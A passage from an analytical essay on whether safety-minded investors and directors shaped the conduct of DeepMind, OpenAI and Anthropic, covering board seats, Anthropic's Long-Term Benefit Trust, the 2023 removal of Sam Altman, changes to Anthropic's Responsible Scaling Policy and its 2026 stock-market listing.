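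If the earlier figures are right, early investors could have helped to protect the Trust, though this wouldn't have let them block a model. Holders of just over a quarter of the votes could block a change under the 75 percent rule, and holders of half the preferred shares could block the other route. Because non-voting shares didn't count towards the 75 percent, Bankman-Fried's large investment made up a much smaller share of the vote than of the company, and the Series A investors kept more influence than the amounts invested would suggest.

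The last important vote for Anthropic's shareholders may have been on the founders' control of the company. Before the listing, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve shares with extra votes for its founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Dario Amodei owned only about 2 percent of the company, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, so without the extra votes he and his co-founders would have needed the support of many other shareholders. A safety-minded investor could reasonably have supported the change if she trusted the founders more than future buyers, but she would have given up most of her own voting power.

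### Keeping out careless investors keeps out careful ones

A hedge fund that wanted faster releases couldn't force them by buying Anthropic's Class A shares and replacing the board. Even if it bought every Class A share, it would lose the general vote, and the Trust would still elect most of the directors. A careful investor who wanted slower releases would face the same obstacles.

At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has voting control, the company for years resisted shareholders who raised child safety at its annual meetings. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve child safety concerns, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a repost of a Reuters article. The shareholders had identified a serious problem but didn't have the votes to make Meta act on it, though the settlement doesn't prove that their proposals would have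 worked.

The case for shielding a lab anyway is that most shareholders want returns. If nearly all shareholder pressure is for speed and revenue, a rule that weakens every shareholder does more good than harm. Anthropic warns buyers that its structure may lead to decisions that hurt the value of their shares. It has already given up some revenue by limiting access to Mythos Preview, a model with powerful hacking abilities, and by choosing not to build image and video generators, though leaving out image generation also freed computing power for its other work. These choices support the view that the founders will sometimes put other goals ahead of sales. But the founders made them before the Class F share existed, so they don't show that the founders needed 50.1 percent of the vote to do so.

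Critics worry about what happens when the founders are wrong. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, asks who can say no when the company's commercial interests and its mission conflict. Anthropic's answer is the Trust, whose members own no stock in the company and are independent of its managers and investors, according to Anthropic (2026). The Trust is a real check, and a shareholder can't sway the trustees by offering to raise the share price. But the trustees work through directors, and they can lose to the company's staff on the designated seat. OpenAI's board also had the formal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but it gave way within days under pressure from employees and investors.

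Making overseers harder to remove also protects bad ones. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) complained that the independent directors of the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's could do great damage to its owner, Unilever, and that Unilever couldn't easily remove them. He was concerned about the owner's money, but the same problem would arise if Anthropic's trustees became careless about safety, since they choose their own successors.

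Shareholders with a large enough stake in a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic, can sue to enforce its directors' duties without winning a vote. The directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. If the company is listed, Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of its shares sue to enforce that duty. They would struggle to win, because the law protects an informed and disinterested decision unless no person of sound judgement would have approved it. A lawsuit might expose a reckless release, but it is unlikely to stop one in time.

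Displacing a less scrupulous investor is therefore much less valuable at the listed Anthropic. Voting now adds almost nothing to *b*, the benefit of a careful holder in the first section's formula, because a careless owner of the same Class A shares can't do much harm with them either.

Funding contracts can still put Anthropic under pressure to raise revenue. Google's agreement allowed it to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, though only $10 billion of Google's promised financing remained after the November sale. A careful investor could in principle tie her funding to safety tests instead, but she would need to offer billions of dollars that Anthropic still wanted to have similar bargaining power.

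## What did safety-minded backers achieve at DeepMind and OpenAI?

Tallinn's fund missed DeepMind's first funding round but bought shares in the Series B and Series C. It held about 1 percent of the company before Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. Tallinn gave that figure in *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, an online exchange in which he called the title sentence "moderately misleading". *Jaan Tallinn*, a short profile from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, lists him as a former director of DeepMind as well as an investor.

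Tallinn came to AI through Yudkowsky. According to Semafor, he was a sceptic until the two talked for four hours at a San Francisco airport restaurant in March 2009.

Demis Hassabis looked for money for DeepMind in Yudkowsky's circle. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article for The Economist's magazine 1843, that Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to the Singularity Summit, a conference about superhuman AI that Yudkowsky's institute had helped to start. Hassabis spoke there in August 2010, but he mainly wanted a minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded it. Thiel later supplied £1.4 million of the £2 million DeepMind raised. At the previous year's summit, Thiel had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about superhuman AI taking too long to arrive.

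DeepMind therefore already had a large investor who wanted AI sooner, and Tallinn didn't displace him. Tallinn may have displaced a similar investor in the later rounds, but there is no public list of the people who wanted those shares and didn't get them.

In an earlier interview with Hsu on the podcast Manifold, Tallinn said he always stays a small investor because his main constraint is to avoid accelerating the company. That fits his investment in DeepMind better than his investment in Anthropic, whose first round he led. Staying small also limits what he can achieve, since a small investor displaces little of other investors' money. His seat on DeepMind's board gave him more influence than his shares did, because each director has one vote regardless of how much stock they own. But nobody has publicly identified a decision at DeepMind that Tallinn changed.

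Elon Musk told CNBC in 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind to "keep an eye on what's going on" rather than to make a profit, according to Fortune (2017). A shareholder who only watches has no effect on the lab, though he may use what he learns elsewhere.

### The ethics board

Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating DeepMind's sale to Google. He could bargain because he had cash in the bank and a plan to fund research by designing games. According to Hodson, the two companies signed the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement the year before the purchase. It gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core technology for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at any intellectual task, if DeepMind ever created it. Hodson's source insisted the agreement had solid legal backing. A second source said all three founders sat on the panel, but its membership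 was still secret in 2019.

The agreement covered only AGI, which didn't exist yet, so Google could still direct the research, products and budgets that led up to it. Someone would also have had to declare that AGI had arrived, and Google would have had a strong incentive to dispute that.

The panel's best-documented meeting, held at Musk's company SpaceX in 2015, went badly for DeepMind. *Book review* quotes Sebastian Mallaby's account of it from *The Infinity Machine*, his history of DeepMind. DeepMind had invited Musk and Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. According to Mallaby, they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they had heard to help start OpenAI. Hassabis felt double-crossed, because he had hoped to keep the best researchers in one team so that nobody would need to race.

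Musk also distrusted Google, particularly its co-founder Larry Page, who thought it "speciesist" to worry about AI replacing humanity. Musk might have backed a rival even without the meeting. But he had invested in DeepMind out of concern about AI, and he then helped create its strongest competitor. If competition makes labs less careful, this is a drawback of investing for influence that we would miss by looking only at Musk's shareholding.

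### How DeepMind lost its independence

DeepMind's health division provided a test of the company's promises before AGI existed. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder, set up the division in 2016 and appointed an outside panel to review its work with hospital patients' data. He wrote that the data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. In November 2018 Google announced that it was absorbing the division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. DeepMind told Hodson that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

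One member of the outside panel, Mike Bracken, had already quit because he worried that the panel was window-dressing. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Suleyman scoffed when Bracken asked for the powers of a non-executive director. DeepMind's spokesperson did not recall this, and the panel's chair, Julian Huppert, said its freedom to speak publicly made it more radical than Bracken acknowledged. That freedom did not enable the panel to stop the takeover.

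DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for more autonomy for the whole company. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had sought, among other things, a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use, arguing that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

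DeepMind's founders didn't get a separate company, largely because DeepMind couldn't easily leave an owner that covered its losses. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff alone and billed other companies in Google's group £54 million. The founders did have some leverage, because many of the researchers felt more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and might have followed him to a competitor. That leverage got them years of negotiation and a good deal of freedom over research.

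In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Hassabis ran the combined unit until August 2026, when he became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) describes the change as part of an upheaval at a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety-minded backers had funded both competitors.

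DeepMind's investors lost their votes and board seats when Google bought their shares in 2014. At the reported price of $600 million, 1 percent of the company was worth about $6 million. A holder of 1 percent can't normally block a sale, because startups' contracts commonly require small shareholders to sell once the main ones have agreed.

An investor's influence could have outlasted the sale only through its terms. If Tallinn had used his board seat to insist on the Ethics Board, he would have achieved something with 1 percent of the shares, at least on paper. Hodson doesn't mention Tallinn in his account of the agreement, but he relied on anonymous sources and wasn't writing about minor shareholders. Even if Tallinn had argued for safeguards, it would be hard to show that he made the difference, because the founders wanted them anyway.

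By 2023 Tallinn could only ask the labs he had funded to pause. He told Semafor he was disappointed that Anthropic and others he had backed hadn't signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems. He said "Plan A failed" because people who worried in private avoided any public step that would address the problem.

### What $30 million bought at OpenAI

Tallinn never put money into OpenAI. He offered to support its safety research and met regularly with Dario Amodei and others there, which suggests that a rich and knowledgeable outsider could be heard without investing. Open Philanthropy wanted more than this kind of access.

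OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed the $30 million grant and Karnofsky's board seat. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. The grant was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it on anything, including making its models more capable. Open Philanthropy expected the funding itself to do some good, but less than the partnership.

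Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for more research on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, and for serious analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation working only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy disclosed close personal ties between Karnofsky and OpenAI's staff.

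The forecast about OpenAI's importance was right. This makes the board seat look like a bargain, but it also makes any help the grant gave OpenAI more consequential. A funder can't cite the lab's importance as a reason to seek influence over it and then ignore that importance when assessing the effect of the money.

OpenAI adopted some unusual commitments while Karnofsky was a director. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if another careful, value-aligned project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. In 2019, OpenAI created a company that could take investors' money, but it capped their returns and left the nonprofit's board in charge. Karnofsky might have shaped these decisions, but OpenAI's founders had talked about safety since 2015, and outsiders don't know what he contributed.

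Open Philanthropy planned informal reviews every year and a deeper one after three years. In the online discussion of the board seat cited in the first section, one participant recalled an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to positive changes, but that a confidentiality agreement prevented her from describing them. This account is second-hand, and nobody can check it. Another participant, who had looked through messages from 2016 and discussed them with Karnofsky, said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them.

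Other defenders of the grant pointed to OpenAI's July 2023 promise to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to alignment over four years. One critic noted that the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.2-fold a year. At that rate, 20 percent of the 2023 level would be under 0.1 percent of the 2027 level. OpenAI dissolved the team responsible in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had led it with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, said on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The promise is also weak evidence of Karnofsky's influence, because he had left OpenAI's board two years earlier.

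Karnofsky defended the grant when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him about it in 2023. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but thought it "highly debatable" whether OpenAI had been bad for the world. He judged the grant separately from that question, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. The transcript garbles his verdict, but he seems to have meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants. He has since joined Anthropic. He knows more about the board seat than almost anyone else, but he was judging his own work and named no decision that he had changed.

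### Was the real price an endorsement?

Hoffman criticized the grant within weeks of its announcement. Some people had called the board seat cheap, since $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion in pledges that OpenAI's founders had announced. Hoffman saw the low price as a sign that Open Philanthropy was really exchanging its approval for the seat.

He objected to the grant whether or not the $30 million mattered to OpenAI. If it did, Open Philanthropy would be helping to scale up an organisation that he thought increased the danger. He expected the harm from an endorsement to come later, when people deciding where to work or give saw that Open Philanthropy was funding both OpenAI and its critics and concluded that the experts approved.

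Commenters on Hoffman's post offered other explanations. OpenAI might have valued Karnofsky's advice and charged for the seat so that it could refuse other organisations without offending them. Or it might have needed the money, since pledges aren't cash. One commenter asked why an organisation with famous founders and all the talent it wanted would need Open Philanthropy's blessing. Hoffman accepted that the first explanation was probably mostly true, but noted that Karnofsky's time was valuable too. He also replied that accepting someone as a donor and director, unlike asking for their advice, makes them a visible supporter.

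During a dispute with Musk in 2024, OpenAI disclosed that the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The total was closer to $135 million than to $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million was about a fifth of it. Hoffman's premise that the sum was trivial looks wrong. But he also had an answer for the case in which it was not trivial, and the larger share strengthens his other objection, that the grant was helping to build a dangerous lab.

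The participant who had consulted Karnofsky disagreed, arguing that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant, which came more than a year after its launch. With less money, it would probably have sought investors and created its for-profit arm sooner, or its first donors would have given more. Open Philanthropy might even have slowed things down slightly by letting OpenAI remain a pure nonprofit for longer.

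A critic in the same discussion compared research to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a breakthrough impressive enough to attract big investors. With $105 million, the chance of at least one breakthrough is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁵, or about 65 percent. Another $30 million raises it to 74 percent. The numbers are invented, but they show how a donation could matter even if the lab would have existed without it. The grant's defender rejected the comparison. The defender had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and had watched it raise repeated funding rounds with a good story and modest milestones.

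That experience makes it more likely that OpenAI would have survived, which the critic hadn't really denied. It is weaker evidence about whether OpenAI would have moved as fast. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and ended his regular support, so the grant probably mattered more in its second and third years than anyone expected in 2017.

There is less evidence for the endorsement effect. One defender of the grant thought its main harm might have been encouraging people worried about AI to work at OpenAI, and guessed that such people had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years. But he also believed that most of them would have worked there without the grant, and that their presence had probably been good overall. Nobody has measured what fraction joined because of Open Philanthropy's approval, but if even a small fraction did, their work could easily have mattered more than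 the $30 million.

### From Karnofsky to Toner

OpenAI's for-profit arm, created in March 2019, limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their money. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and investors could tell from the documents that the directors could ignore their wishes. OpenAI also warned investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation".

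Karnofsky left the board in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University, joined the board that September. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, so the board again had a director with ties to the funder. But Open Philanthropy's three years of payments to OpenAI had ended, and Toner owed her duties to OpenAI's mission.

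On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three directors had left earlier that year, and six remained. Four of them voted to remove Altman: Sutskever, Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora. The other two were Altman himself and his co-founder Greg Brockman. If one of Altman's allies had held Toner's seat, the board would presumably have split three to three and he would have kept his job.

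Toner's presence on the board therefore probably made a difference that a more conventional director's would not have. This is the best evidence from either lab for the argument's third premise, that a careful holder can act differently from her replacement. Her experience also shows how little a director may know, since she later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

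According to Stokel-Walker, however, an independent review concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. The two are hard to separate, because directors can't oversee safety if they don't trust what the chief executive tells them. But the board hadn't found a dangerous model and tried to stop its release.

### How investors without votes won

Altman was back within days. Microsoft had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did, but it could offer jobs to Altman, Brockman and any staff who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to take those jobs unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too.

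The staff had several reasons to want Altman back. Many were loyal to him, and the board had barely explained itself. They also stood to lose money if the company collapsed, because investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

The directors had the legal power to refuse. Toner reportedly told OpenAI's executives that even destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But if the staff had moved to Microsoft, the board would have been left in control of a company with almost no employees. Microsoft already had rights to use OpenAI's technology, so much the same people would have continued the same work there, without a nonprofit in control.

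Microsoft's investment gave it leverage because OpenAI still needed its money and computers. Open Philanthropy's leverage came from a board seat, and it had paid out its money years before. A safety-minded backer who pays at the start and relies on a vote is therefore in a weaker position than one who can withhold the next payment. Matching Microsoft's leverage in 2023 would have taken billions of dollars, and investing that much would have done a great deal to speed OpenAI up.

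The people who wanted Altman back in charge of OpenAI prevailed over directors who had the undisputed right to remove him, though the investors didn't get everything. Altman accepted the independent review and returned without his board seat, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Microsoft got only an observer's seat, which it gave up in 2024. But Toner and McCauley left, and Altman regained his seat after the review.

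The day after the dismissal, one participant in an online discussion of the grant worried that Altman and Brockman would return and remove the safety-focused directors, as happened, or start a less careful lab. He still thought it had been good to have safety-focused people on the board. Another participant saw a substantial chance that the decision would prove a major blunder, and a smaller chance that it would prove one of the best ever made.

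On the evidence so far, the OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in 2023 looks more like a blunder than a success. The directors used their strongest power without preparing staff or investors, and lost the chance to use it again. A director's influence depends on skill and timing as well as votes, so a safety-minded investor can't assume that a like-minded director will achieve much. But conditions were different when Karnofsky took his board seat in 2017. OpenAI was then a small nonprofit whose staff had no shares to lose, so the failure in 2023 doesn't show that the seat achieved nothing in its early years.

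### Who controls OpenAI now

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, objected. In October 2025 they accepted a version that left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. In the table, the Foundation's stake comes from Stokel-Walker's November 2026 report, and the other stakes come from OpenAI's announcement of the restructuring.

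| Holder | Share of the company | Powers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | Appoints and removes every director; its safety committee can halt a release |
| Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | Rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032 |
| Employees and other investors | About 47% in October 2025 | No power to choose directors against the Foundation's wishes |
| Open Philanthropy | None | None |

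The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if OpenAI's value rises tenfold within 15 years. But it gave up the term that would have ended Microsoft's rights when OpenAI built AGI, leaving the nonprofit to govern AGI for the public's benefit. Microsoft can now use AGI commercially until 2032. Like DeepMind's agreement with Google, the original arrangement delayed its main protection until AGI arrived, and OpenAI bargained that protection away before then.

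The safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds, which is a stronger power than any Karnofsky had as one director among several. Normally, though, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. When the deal was struck, the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had campaigned against the original proposal, doubted that they would have the "intestinal fortitude" to block a product worth billions. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that the overlap between the Foundation's board and the company's is also a weakness, because directors who sit on both may be dazzled by the potential profits.

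The settlement required the Foundation to add another director who did not sit on the company's board. In September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy at the time of the 2017 grant. He is also an observer on the company's board. A safety-minded funder might well have chosen him, but no such funder obtained the seat by funding OpenAI.

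Charity law did more than any donor's board seat to preserve the nonprofit's control of OpenAI. OpenAI's first backers received no shares, but because they gave to a charity, public officials could later object to how it used its assets. DeepMind's investors had no comparable protection. Once Google had paid them, only Google and DeepMind's founders could enforce the promises made at the sale.

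## What did safety-minded shareholders achieve at Anthropic?

Anthropic should have been easier for a worried investor to influence than DeepMind or OpenAI. Its founders left OpenAI partly because they thought it wasn't focused enough on safety, according to people who spoke to Semafor, and Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Dario Amodei was leaving. The founders and their lead investor wanted much the same thing, which probably made the founders more willing to listen to their backers. But it also makes the backers' influence hard to detect, since the founders might have acted the same way without them.

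### A director and an observer

Tallinn got the director he wanted in Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy while on Anthropic's board. Moskovitz, another investor and Open Philanthropy's main funder, may also have wanted him there. Even so, this is the clearest case of Anthropic giving a safety-minded investor something he had asked for.

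Muehlhauser left the board in May 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to Anthropic's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*, which Longterm Wiki dates to May 29. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chose Kreps, who was chief executive of the data software company Confluent, and Anthropic presented his appointment and Muehlhauser's departure as separate. Daniela Amodei thanked Muehlhauser for guidance that had helped the company through its "first phase of growth", but she didn't mention any decision he had changed.

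| Date | Directors other than Dario and Daniela Amodei | Chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | Razavi, Muehlhauser | None |
| June 2024 | Razavi, Kreps | Kreps |
| First half of 2026 | Razavi, Kreps, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell, Vas Narasimhan | All except Razavi |

None of the four directors the Trust chose built his reputation in AI safety. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Liddell was Microsoft's finance chief, and Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis. They may be careful directors, but they aren't the kind of specialist Tallinn had argued for.

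Muehlhauser's seat would probably have passed to the Trust soon anyway. When he left, the plan was for the Trust to choose two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. But according to Anthropic, the Trust's appointees became a majority only when Narasimhan joined in 2026. For more than a year, the board had neither Tallinn's preferred director nor the planned Trust majority.

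Less is known about Moskovitz's role. The New York Times, as quoted by Jacobine, used the past tense for his time as a board observer but gave no end date and named no successor. According to the same article, he had donated to OpenAI early on and fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, which Anthropic was supposed to avoid.

Some of the ties between Anthropic and its backers had little to do with shares. Ellen has written that Holden Karnofsky advised Moskovitz to invest. Karnofsky, Daniela Amodei's husband, had co-founded Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna and was working at Anthropic by early 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Someone with those connections could get the founders' attention without owning stock, so if Moskovitz's circle did persuade Anthropic of something, the stake may not have been the reason.

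### The pause letter

The 2023 open letter calling for a pause is the clearest example of Anthropic not doing what a backer wanted. Tallinn's Future of Life Institute organised the letter, so Anthropic's leaders must have known his view. Jack Clark, a co-founder, said that Anthropic has a policy of not signing petitions. The company welcomed the debate about how to make AI safer but did not commit to a pause.

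Anthropic's refusal to sign the open letter shows that the lead investor in its first round couldn't get a public gesture he cared about, only two years after that round. It doesn't show that Muehlhauser, who was probably on the board at the time, lost an argument there, because directors don't usually vote on whether to sign an open letter.

Signing the letter would also have been a weak safeguard, because the letter bound nobody. A lab could have signed and carried on, or declined and still gone slowly. Anthropic's written policy on when it would pause was a more important test.

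### Dropping the promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined levels of capability at which a model would become more dangerous, and listed the protections each level required. If Anthropic couldn't put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that such policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

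On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced this promise with a more flexible system. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, and rules for publishing risk reports and having outsiders review them. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

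Karnofsky defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones. But he admitted that people could easily have taken the policy as a binding promise.

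In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic had basically given up on hard barriers to releasing a model and would now rely on arguments it found reasonable. He credited the company for saying so openly, which he thought was better than silently breaking its old commitments.

Karnofsky, who had run Open Philanthropy, advocated the change, so it wasn't quite a defeat for the safety-minded backers. The people who worried most about AI in 2021 no longer agreed about whether one lab should promise to stop, so a shareholder chosen for being careful might have voted for either version.

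Shareholders had no vote on the policy. Anthropic's board approves changes to it after consulting the Trust. The company published three further versions by 26 May, so anyone who had won a concession would have had to keep defending it. Managers and staff who work on the policy every day are much better placed to do that than an investor who hears about a revision late.

### The stock-market listing

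In September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman both called for AI development to slow down, and OpenAI postponed its own listing (Huo, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*). Altman called going public "ill-advised", while Anthropic went ahead, seeking a $2 trillion valuation (Randall, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*). Of the two labs, only Anthropic had well-known safety-minded shareholders, yet it was the one that listed. The comparison is crude, because OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait, but it doesn't suggest that Anthropic's shareholders were holding it back.

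Anthropic's filing for the listing also put conditions on its call for a slowdown. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company would let outside evaluators work inside it, but would take the other steps only if the whole industry did. He describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

Moskovitz spoke up on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. He said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and told the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic "and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." He had also posted on social media that he feared society would lose control of the technology.

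In the Times passage that Jacobine quotes, Moskovitz doesn't ask Anthropic to delay its listing. Asking a lab to slow down is different from asking it to list later, and safety-minded shareholders could even have wanted the listing, since Tallinn has said that the difficulty of selling private shares limited his giving. The listing is therefore weaker evidence about the backers' influence than the pause letter. The stronger evidence is that Moskovitz, a founding investor and former board observer, was publicly asking for a slowdown that he evidently hadn't got in private.

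Amodei could reply that he also wants a slowdown. He and Moskovitz may disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should slow down before its rivals do. Moskovitz's phrase "Anthropic and everyone else" doesn't settle this, although naming Anthropic first would be odd if he thought it was already doing its part.

### "Not a safe AI company"

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories ranged from AI safety researchers to people who want AI built as fast as possible. They included Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The Center accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as an advantage, dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

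Anthropic had already answered the second charge in February, when it argued that pausing was pointless if competitors kept going. The first charge overlaps with Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. A company can think a technology is dangerous and still prefer to build it first without strictly contradicting itself, but critics object that every lab can reason that way.

The statement also accuses Anthropic of using its reputation for safety to court investors, staff and the public. If this is true, the early backers helped it do so. Tallinn has conceded that being able to name "aligned" investors may have helped Anthropic recruit, so his stake could have lent the company credibility even when it gave him no control.

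The mix of signatories is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic had spread well beyond the safety community. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic is less safe than other labs, because people who want faster AI may have signed for reasons Tallinn would have disliked.

### Tallinn turns to governments

Early in December, Tallinn told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people lost control of AI. He said AI was helping to build more AI and "that process needs to stop". Dina reports that he would let people keep using existing models during a moratorium. Tallinn thought no government had yet realised what was about to happen.

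He had hoped to steer the company as an investor, but he now praised the Trump administration for overruling it by stopping the public release of one of its most advanced models, which he called a step in the right direction. He had increasingly favored government intervention for years. In 2023 he already thought the best thing governments could do was to cap the computing power used to train new models.

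In the same week Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued against one possible limit on training. OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits based partly on how well a model predicts text before the later training that teaches it skills such as coding. Kaplan agreed that the measure was useful but thought that capping it alone would push labs towards more of the later training, which could be riskier. He didn't reject limits in general. But Tallinn wanted a halt, while Anthropic was still discussing which measurements would make a good limit.

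### Who explains Anthropic's restraint?

Anthropic has sometimes held back in ways its safety-minded backers would have liked. Tallinn told Semafor that Anthropic could have released the first Claude much earlier but waited to address safety concerns. Claude came out in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT, which made OpenAI famous, so the delay may have set Anthropic back a great deal.

This episode fits the weak version of the displacement argument better than any other. While Anthropic was delaying Claude's release, its outside funding came largely from people worried about AI, and Spark Capital hadn't yet joined the board. A venture firm that had led the Series A might have demanded a product sooner. But nobody has reported such a demand, or said that Tallinn or Muehlhauser asked for the delay. Tallinn had good reason to mention any part he played, but he gave the credit to Anthropic.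 The founders most likely chose the delay themselves, and the investors can claim at most that they didn't obstruct it.

The founders also account for most of Anthropic's published safety research. Tallinn singled out Constitutional AI, a method of constraining a model with a set of written principles. The founders had left OpenAI to do this kind of work, and they hired others who wanted to do it too. The backers helped pay for it, but they also paid for making the models more capable, and a less careful investor's money would have covered the same salaries.

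Staff may be a stronger check than shareholders. A lab that depends on a few hundred scarce researchers has to take their threats to quit seriously, whereas an investor who has already paid for his shares can't take the money back. One employee who joined in 2021 has described writing down the events that would make him quit, some before he joined and others when topics such as the scaling policy and the Trust came up. They included a severe or wilful violation of the scaling policy, misleading the public about it, and abolishing the Trust without a good replacement.

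These lines also leave room for judgement. Another participant in that discussion thought that Anthropic's leaders had left a convenient misunderstanding of the policy uncorrected. The employee disagreed with many criticisms of Anthropic, and wrote that if he had agreed with them, he would have left and spoken out years earlier. Staff will rarely use their power against founders they trust, and people who lack that trust are less likely to join.

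In November 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model, according to Hindustan Times' *'Extinction in few years'* (2026). Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Of Anthropic's recent decisions, the delay is the closest to what Tallinn and Moskovitz wanted.

It is still hard to credit safety-minded shareholders with the slowdown announcement. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown since September, and safety researchers, protesters and customers were all watching the company. Hornstein's *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* reports that the slowdown pledges made some startup customers uneasy, so the announcement could have cost Anthropic business. Kaplan's argument about training limits also applies here. If later stages of training now supply much of a model's ability, Anthropic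 can delay pre-training and still improve its models.

### Investors in the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's fight with the US Department of Defense best shows how ordinary investors treat the company. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides had been at odds since at least early December 2025, according to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026).

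At the end of February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which could stop military contractors from using Claude. The Pentagon contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue. But business customers supplied about 80 percent of its revenue, and many of them also worked for the government or didn't want to anger it.

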